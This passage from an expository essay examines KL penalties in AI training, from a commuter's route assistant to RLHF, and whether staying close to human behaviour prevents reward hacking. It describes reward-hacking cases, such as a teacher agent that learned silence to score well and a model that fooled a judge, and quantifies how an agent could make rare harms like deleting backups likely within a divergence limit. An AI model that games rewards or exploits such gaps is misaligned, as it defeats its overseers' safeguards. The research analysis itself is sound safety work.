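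An assistant has reason to serve a person's habits because it can observe them, whereas it can only infer her values. A habit may also reflect something the assistant's model leaves out, such as ice on the new road in January. But people also form habits under bad conditions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's point that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. If the new road had been closed for years, an assistant that served her habits would keep her off it after it reopened.

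An assistant that aims for the choice a person would make without limits has the advantage of treating her mistakes as mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour models in which people make rational use of limited resources, partly because these models connect preferences with how someone would act if she were more thoughtful and better informed. They suggest that such models may also avoid the problem that many rewards fit the same behaviour. This seems too optimistic unless something else determines the default, because the KL-penalised model is one of them and has the same problem.

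The commuter's attention will also be limited when she follows the assistant's advice. The best route for someone with unlimited attention might have eleven turns, and she could miss one. The assistant can allow for this by predicting what she will do. That does not require counting her effort as a harm, and whether the assistant should do so depends on what the penalty represents.

If the KL term represents mental effort that she finds unpleasant, leaving it out would ignore an unpleasant part of her morning. If it represents habit, the formula may only describe which way she tends to turn, and turning the other way need not be unpleasant. If it represents distrust, the assistant would help her more by giving her reliable journey times than by sparing her the new road.

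We cannot settle this from her choices, because a KL limit of 0.114 nats would produce the same ones as a penalty weight of 1. With a limit there is no penalty to subtract, so her average morning when left alone would be worth 0.32 instead of 0.20. The key-pressing experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that people give up some reward to avoid complexity, which favours a penalty over a limit, but they do not show that the fitted penalty measures how much worse off people feel. An assistant should therefore be slow to subtract a fitted penalty from someone's welfare unless she says the effort bothers her or there is some other sign that it does.

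Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating preferences as the target. People construct preferences from reasons and values, and sometimes have no fixed rate for trading one value against another. The commuter may be unable to say how many minutes a view of the river is worth, in which case a single number for the scenic road is falsely precise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet the standards of a *good assistant*, which admits what it doesn't know, helps people make informed choices and does not manipulate them. They leave society to negotiate the exact standards. A good assistant would probably tell the commuter about the six minutes, offer directions and let her decide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward can be adequate in narrow settings such as travel planning, so the objection matters more for an assistant that advises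 someone on many parts of her life for years than for the commute.

### When the assistant changes the default

Over years, an assistant's advice becomes part of the behaviour that forms the reference policy. Suppose a faulty assistant sends the commuter along the scenic road until her default gives it a probability of 0.98, with 0.01 for each of the others. Her values have not changed, but she now takes the scenic road on 91% of mornings even when left to choose. An assistant that serves habits would count this as success. An assistant that infers her values using her reference policy from before the faulty advice would conclude that she prefers the scenic road to the usual one by 38 minutes, when she would rather save six minutes.

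*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that training methods which assume fixed preferences can reward an AI system for influencing those preferences in ways people may not want, even if nobody intends it. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change, and finds that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious.

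A designer could try to protect the commuter by measuring her reference policy before the assistant arrives and always using that policy to calculate her effort. The assistant could then gain nothing by changing her default. But suppose good directions eventually made the new road her habit, with a default probability of 0.95. Taking it every morning would then require only 0.05 units of effort, while the calculation based on her old reference policy would still give 1.90. Under that calculation, her best policy would be to return to the slower road on two mornings in three.

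## Whether staying close to human behaviour keeps an agent safe

The assistants described so far went wrong because their model of the person was wrong, but an assistant can also go wrong because of a flawed reward. Designers can rarely write down everything they care about, so they train agents on a substitute, called a proxy reward. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy by doing something the designers did not want. A common defence is to penalise the agent for departing from human behaviour, in the hope that people would not do the unwanted thing.

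### The penalty in language-model training

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard way to train a language model on people's preferences. Developers start with a network trained to predict a huge collection of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, then train it to imitate good answers written by people. Next, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a KL penalty for departing from the version that imitated people. In the notation used for the commuter, the prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the imitating model is the reference policy ρ.

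Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the single highest-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward model. Someone who asked for a poem twice would get the same poem. In practice, the text becomes repetitive and less fluent.

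With the penalty, the best policy is again ρ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z, where Q is now the reward model's score. This is the Bayesian update described earlier, with the score as the evidence. Korbak and colleagues show that training optimises towards the network closest to the posterior, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectory. This Bayesian interpretation explains the penalty's form and why it preserves variety.

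Staying close to human behaviour does not make an agent safe. KL-regularised training is equivalent to a Bayesian update that treats the reward as evidence, so a wrong reward leads to wrong conclusions. Suppose the reference model responds to a medical question with "I don't know" 20% of the time and with a confident, made-up answer 5% of the time. If the reward model wrongly scores the made-up answer 2 points higher than "I don't know", and the KL penalty weight λ is 0.5, training raises the odds of the made-up answer against "I don't know" from 1:4 to nearly 14:1.

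Developers no longer use the penalty everywhere. In 2024, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models were trained with one. But *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it in 2025 for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The developers of Kimi kept it to make training more stable. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) still treats it as standard for rewards learned from human preferences. This evidence comes from published recipes, and developers who keep theirs private may do something else.

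The reference model is also only a rough stand-in for a trusted person. It was first trained on text by all kinds of authors, and Korbak and colleagues note that such models reproduce the offensiveness and dishonesty in that text. It was then trained to imitate good answers, but these cover only some of the situations in which it will be used. In the rest, its output is a guess at what a careful person would do.

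### The safety argument

Suppose a company lets an AI agent maintain its computers, and the outcome it most wants to avoid is that the agent deletes the backups. The argument that a KL penalty would prevent this has four premises:

1. The company's trusted engineers would not delete the backups.
2. The reference policy, which imitates the engineers, is almost as unlikely to delete them.
3. If the agent stays close to the reference policy, outcomes that are rare under that policy remain rare.
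4. An agent that stays this close can still do enough useful work.

The company only needs to trust the engineers to avoid this particular outcome, so the first premise can be modest. Even the modest premise is false for some outcomes. An agent that imitates drivers will speed if they do, as the reckless driver example showed.

The claim about rare outcomes can be made exact. Grouping everything that might happen into "backups deleted" and "backups not deleted" can only reduce the KL divergence. If the probability of deletion is p under the reference policy and q under the agent's, the divergence over the whole episode is therefore at least

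q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

| Probability under the agent's policy | Nats needed if p is one in a million | Nats needed if p is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 6.2 | 9.7 |
| 100% | 13.8 | 20.7 |

A limit of one nat would thus keep the probability of an outcome that is one in a million under the human policy below 10%. Whether that is safe enough depends on the outcome. A 1% chance of losing the backups would worry most companies, and a divergence of only 0.08 nats is enough to allow it.

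The limit must also apply to the whole episode. If the agent departs from the reference by an average of 0.0062 nats per step over 1,000 steps, the total is 6.2 nats, enough to make the probability of deletion 50%. The agent could also follow the reference exactly for 999 steps and use all 6.2 nats on the remaining one.

Penalising KL divergence from human behaviour with a fixed weight λ gives a weaker guarantee than limiting the divergence, because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. If the proxy reward for a one-in-a-million outcome is too high by 13.8λ, the outcome's probability rises to about one half. At λ = 0.1, that is an error of only 1.4 units.

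Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, show how easily such an error can go unnoticed. In their model, one good output is worth 0 and several bad ones are worth −1, but an automated judge gives the bad ones a positive score. Suppose that score is 1 and the reference policy produces a bad output once in a thousand times. If experts checked the judge on 100 typical outputs, they would have a 90% chance of seeing no bad ones and concluding that the judge was accurate. But after training against that judge at λ = 0.1, the model would produce bad outputs 96% of the time. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore recommend asking experts to label outputs that training might make common, even if they are rare now. In their experiments with clinical notes and with flattery, correcting the judge on such outputs reduced reward hacking, while correcting it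 on typical ones did not.

### When the reference is only an imitation

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, dispute the premise that a reference policy is almost as safe as the trusted people it imitates. Behavioural cloning reduces KL(trusted‖reference), but safety depends on KL(agent‖trusted), which penalises the agent for doing things that those people don't. Because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, KL(agent‖trusted) can be large even when the agent is close to the reference and the reference is close to the people.

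Suppose the engineers would never delete the backups, but the imitation gives deletion a probability of one in a thousand. This error adds only 0.001 nats to KL(trusted‖reference), so training does little to correct it. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the engineers. An agent that deletes the backups half the time has a divergence of only 2.8 nats from the imitation, compared with 6.2 if the imitation had given deletion a probability of one in a million. The lower probability would protect the backups much better, but training barely favours it.

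Cohen and colleagues prove that, in one important case, more data fixes this extremely slowly. They consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns a weight to every computer program that could have produced the engineers' behaviour. A program's initial weight halves with each additional bit of length.

Suppose the records end in 2029. One program predicts that engineers will always behave as they did in the records. Another predicts the same behaviour until the first day of 2030, then whatever earns the most reward. Both fit the records equally well, so no amount of data from before 2030 can change their relative weights. If the second program needs 20 more bits of instructions, it has about a millionth of the weight of the first. From 2030, the agent can behave as the second program predicts, and its total divergence from the imitator will be at most 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, however long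 it continues.

The theorem generalises this to any unprecedented event. There is always a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward from that event onwards, and its divergence is at most about the number of bits needed to describe the event, the reward function, the target level of reward and a search for good plans. The amount of training data does not appear in the bound. More data helps only because simple events happen and are then no longer unprecedented, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous data sets.

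How much this matters depends on the length of the description, which the theorem does not give. If the description took 1,000 bits, the theorem would guarantee a dangerous policy only within about 690 nats, and a limit of 10 nats might still be safe. But an agent that departs from its reference by 0.01 nats per token reaches 690 nats after 69,000 tokens, which is not much for an agent that works for days. The theorem also shows only that such a policy exists, and an agent would have to be capable enough to find it. No real network is an ideal Bayesian imitator, either. A network might learn that engineers do not change character on New Year's Day, but its designers would have to show that it had.

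### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in a real language model, Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student. The original Mixtral played the student and served as the reference policy. The agent's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

The researchers limited the divergence for the whole conversation to 10 or 20 nats. They had first tried the usual per-token penalty, but it either failed to restrain the agent once the agent found a high-reward strategy or stopped the agent from learning at all.

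With a KL limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply gave the agent a reward of 0.5 because it counted as neutral. Short exchanges let the agent fit more of these rewards into the conversation. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. Once the conversation was silent, the reference model predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent fell silent only some of the time. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the original Mixtral's teaching to the trained agent's in 89% of pairs for the 20-nat limit and 85% for the 10-nat limit.

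If a policy makes an outcome certain while staying within 10 nats of the reference policy, the reference policy must produce that outcome with a probability of at least about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher who repeatedly ignored a student saying things like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent stayed close to the imitation model but was much further from the people that model imitated. They did not measure how often real teachers behave this way.

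The researchers also made the conversation longer without raising the limit on total divergence. The divergence per token fell, but the agent was silent for at least as large a share of the time. This supports their advice to measure total divergence rather than divergence per token. The experiment does not test the whole theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to earning a high reward. It also involved only a few training runs, and the researchers discarded one of the four with the 10-nat limit because that agent had not learned to earn much reward.

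### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any still reasonably plausible model of the engineers assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks a person for help.

Suppose there are two plausible models of an engineer. In the first, the engineer restarts the server 90% of the time and waits 10% of the time. In the second, the engineer restarts it 70% of the time, waits 29.9% of the time, and deletes the backups 0.1% of the time. The cautious imitator restarts the server 70% of the time, waits 10% of the time, and asks for help the remaining 20% of the time. It never deletes the backups, because the first model gives that action zero probability. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the two models, so it might delete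 the backups.

If the true model of the engineers is among the plausible models, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the engineers do. Any agent within a given KL limit of the imitator is then also within that limit of the engineers, as the safety argument requires. The true model remains among the plausible ones with high probability if the threshold for dropping models is low enough. With a low threshold, the imitator also asks for help more often, though its requests become rarer over time.

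Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a language model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. One approximation would be to train several networks and use the lowest probability any of them gives. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the networks might make the same mistake.

### Errors with heavy tails

Even with a perfect reference policy, a small divergence may not be enough to keep an agent safe. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is what the designers value and X is the error. They show that the outcome depends on how often X is extremely large under the reference policy.

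An error has a light tail if its probability of exceeding t falls at least exponentially as t grows, and a heavy tail if that probability falls more slowly. The table compares a heavy-tailed error, which exceeds t with probability 1/t², with a light-tailed error, which exceeds t with probability e^(−t). In each row, the agent produces errors of at least t just often enough to add 10 units to its average reward.

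| Size of error, t | How often the agent produces it | KL in nats, heavy tail | KL in nats, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

If the reward error has a heavy tail, the agent can gain unlimited reward with as little divergence from the reference policy as it likes, by exploiting larger errors less often. The normalising total Z in the formula for the best policy is then infinite, so no policy has the highest score, whatever the value of λ. Kwa and colleagues show that these high-reward policies may be no better than the reference by the designers' own standards, a failure they call catastrophic Goodhart.

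Rare outcomes are still rare here, since the agent exploits the error in only one episode in 100,000. But the reward no longer gives the agent a reason to do anything useful, and even that rate may be too high if the exploit is harmful enough.

The penalty works much better if the error has a light tail and is independent of V. In that case, V grows without limit as λ shrinks, provided that V also has a light tail and can take arbitrarily high values. But Kwa and colleagues think real errors are probably not independent of V. For example, a reward model that overrates confident answers makes its largest errors on answers that are confidently wrong.

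They also tested two open reward models. One scored 16,000 pieces of text written by a language model, and the scores looked roughly like a bell curve, which has a light tail. Results for random strings of tokens were less clear. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 units of reward. This is reassuring about those two models, but it isn't evidence about other kinds of reward, such as an agent's profit from trading.

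Catastrophic Goodhart also occurs only if training finds the extreme policies. Kwa and colleagues think this is more likely when designers fix a limit on the divergence. More frequent exploits would increase the divergence, but more extreme ones need not. A simple remedy is to cap the reward, which removes the tail. An agent can still exploit a capped reward, though, as experiments with automated judges show.

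### Quantilisers and penalties on visited situations

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a stricter way of staying close to a reference policy. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, whose goal takes no account of whether it crashes the market. Taylor's *quantiliser* would instead consider plans a human trader might come up with, rank them by expected profit, and choose at random from, say, the top 1%.

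A quantiliser that samples from the top 1% of the reference policy's plans can make any plan at most 100 times as likely as it was under that policy, so a one-in-a-million crash becomes at most a one-in-10,000 crash. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is log 100, or 4.6 nats. An agent limited only by the same KL divergence could raise the probability of the crash to 38%, because a KL limit restricts an average over everything the agent does rather than each outcome separately.

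The quantiliser must choose between whole plans, because choosing from the better half of its options at each of 20 steps could make an outcome about a million times as likely. It also keeps the weakness of an imitated reference policy. If the imitation gives the crash a probability of one in a thousand, the quantiliser could cause it one time in ten. If the agent's errors in estimating profit are heavy-tailed, the top 1% may consist mostly of plans whose profits it has badly overestimated. Kwa and colleagues prove that under such errors, as the minimum score for choosing a plan rises, the chosen plans eventually do no better than those from the reference policy.

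*Correlated Proxies* (2024) changes both the distance and what it is measured on. A car that steers one degree further left than usual hardly departs from its usual actions, but within seconds it is in the wrong lane. The paper therefore compares how often the agent and the reference policy visit each situation and take each action there, written μ and μ_ref. It uses the chi-squared divergence

χ² = Σ μ_ref (μ/μ_ref)² − 1.

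The χ² divergence squares the probability ratio, so it penalises increases in the probability of rare events much more heavily than KL divergence does. Raising an event's probability from one in a million to 50% gives a χ² of about 250,000, compared with a KL divergence of 6.2.

The method assumes that the proxy and the true reward have some positive correlation r under the reference policy. If we measure each reward in standard deviations under that policy, we can write the proxy as r times the true reward plus an unrelated error with standard deviation √(1 − r²). Moving to a new policy can change the average of that error by at most its standard deviation times √χ². It follows that

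true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √(1 − r²) √χ²] / r.

If r is 0.8, the proxy improves by one standard deviation, and √χ² is 1, then the true reward must improve by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the corresponding penalty weight as √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, so the agent has to stay closer to the reference policy when the proxy is less correlated with the true reward.

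In every environment tested, all known for reward hacking, penalties on visited situations led to higher true reward than penalties on actions. The chi-squared penalty was also less sensitive to its weight than the KL penalty. Its guarantee is stronger than any the KL penalty provides, but the designer has to know r, which means measuring the true reward on at least some examples. The rewards must also have finite variance, unlike the heavy-tailed error in the table. And because the guarantee only compares the agent with the reference policy, it gives little protection if that policy is already dangerous.

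### When no penalty weight works

The remaining premise is that an agent kept this close to human behaviour can still do enough useful work. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested this in four small grid worlds in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. In one, the agent should push a box upwards, but it can earn five points without doing anything useful by pressing a certain cell. In another, it should collect diamonds and avoid rocks, but it can flip a switch that makes rocks look valuable.

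For each world they trained a safe policy without access to the exploit, a policy that exploited the proxy, and an ideal policy that learned from the true reward. They then used the safe policy as the reference and checked whether any penalty weight would rank the ideal policy above the other two.

There may be no λ that prevents the exploit and still allows the improvement. Suppose the safe policy earns a proxy reward of 10 with no divergence, the ideal policy earns 12 with a divergence of 3, and the exploiting policy earns 20 with a divergence of 4. The ideal policy beats the safe one only if λ is below 0.67, and beats the exploiting one only if λ is above 8, so no value of λ makes it the best of the three.

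Usually, no suitable weight existed. When the policies chose better actions with exponentially higher probability, there was a suitable weight in every run of one world and in no run of the other three. When the policies nearly always took the best action, there was one in at most 60% of the runs in any world, and never in the world with the rocks. Comparing visited situations with the square root of chi-squared instead of KL helped in some cases but did not remove the problem.

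The test is demanding because it compares only three fixed policies. Training with the penalty might have found a fourth that improved on the safe policy without reaching the ideal, and a designer may be happy with that. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that careful tuning of λ will always separate good ideas from bad ones, because the penalty measures only how unusual a policy is. Opryshko and colleagues instead have the agent predict how a surprising experience would change its behaviour, and discard the experience if the new behaviour would be worse by its current values. Their agents performed about as well as the ideal ones. The method needs initial data without exploits, and it fails if the agent has already learned to value the exploit.

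Ackermann and colleagues try instead to separate improvements from exploits by the shape of the proxy reward. They argue that an exploit is often at a sharp peak, where a slight change in the answer, such as an extra bracket, changes the score a lot. Their method, gradient regularisation, penalises the steepness of the training objective so that the model settles where the reward is flatter. They trained small language models on school mathematics problems, with answers judged either by a rule or by another language model. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

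| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5 billion parameters | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

In the last row, the model trained without a KL penalty learned to fool the judge and almost stopped solving problems, even though the judge's scores could only range from 1 to 5. The penalty prevented this. When a rule checked the answers instead, there was less to exploit, and the penalty made the smaller model worse. This fits with why some developers drop the penalty for tasks whose answers a rule can check.

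Gradient regularisation did best in all four rows, but the largest model in the study had only 3 billion parameters, and the theory behind the method assumes continuous actions rather than words. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favour an exploit that happens to be flat. A judge that gave high marks to every polite answer, right or wrong, might be open to such an exploit.

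They also studied a KL penalty whose reference is reset to the current model from time to time. On a summarising task, this raised one model's win rate against reference summaries from 62% to 78%. But they show that the best policy after *i* resets is the same as the best policy with the original reference and a penalty weight of λ/*i*. After ten resets, the proxy would have to overrate a one-in-a-million outcome by 1.4λ, instead of 13.8λ, to make it as likely as not. Resets may improve training, but a designer who relies on closeness to people has to measure divergence from the original reference.

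Hahami and colleagues suggest making the reward itself more cautious by using several reward models and lowering an answer's score when they disagree. If the models' scores follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, the cautious score is m − v/(2λ). This applies the earlier idea of an adversary to beliefs about the reward. The method does not help when all the reward models overrate the same answer.

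### What the penalty achieves

The KL penalty keeps a language model fluent and varied, and it can prevent or delay exploitation of a flawed reward. In an experiment by Leo Gao and colleagues in 2023, true quality first rose and then fell as models moved further from their reference, so staying close avoided the worst of the decline. But *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence from the reference. In driving and Diplomacy, the penalty also helped agents follow human conventions, which a reward for reaching a destination or winning does not specify.

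A designer can rely on the penalty to prevent a particular disaster only after checking how probable the disaster is under the reference policy and how large the total divergence can become. A probability of one in a million is hard to check by sampling. Even 100,000 test runs without a deleted backup would rule out only probabilities above about one in 33,000, with 95% confidence. An agent could raise that probability to 50% with a total divergence of 4.5 nats. A separate safeguard, such as refusing the agent permission to delete backups, does not depend on these estimates.

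Even if the penalty made agents safe, that would not be evidence that a similar penalty shapes human decisions. Mathematically, a KL limit of 0.08 nats keeps an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy at or below about 1%, however that policy was produced. The engineers might avoid deleting backups out of habit, to save effort, from fear of being sacked, or because they understand what backups are for. A clone of their behaviour would be equally useful as a reference in each case.
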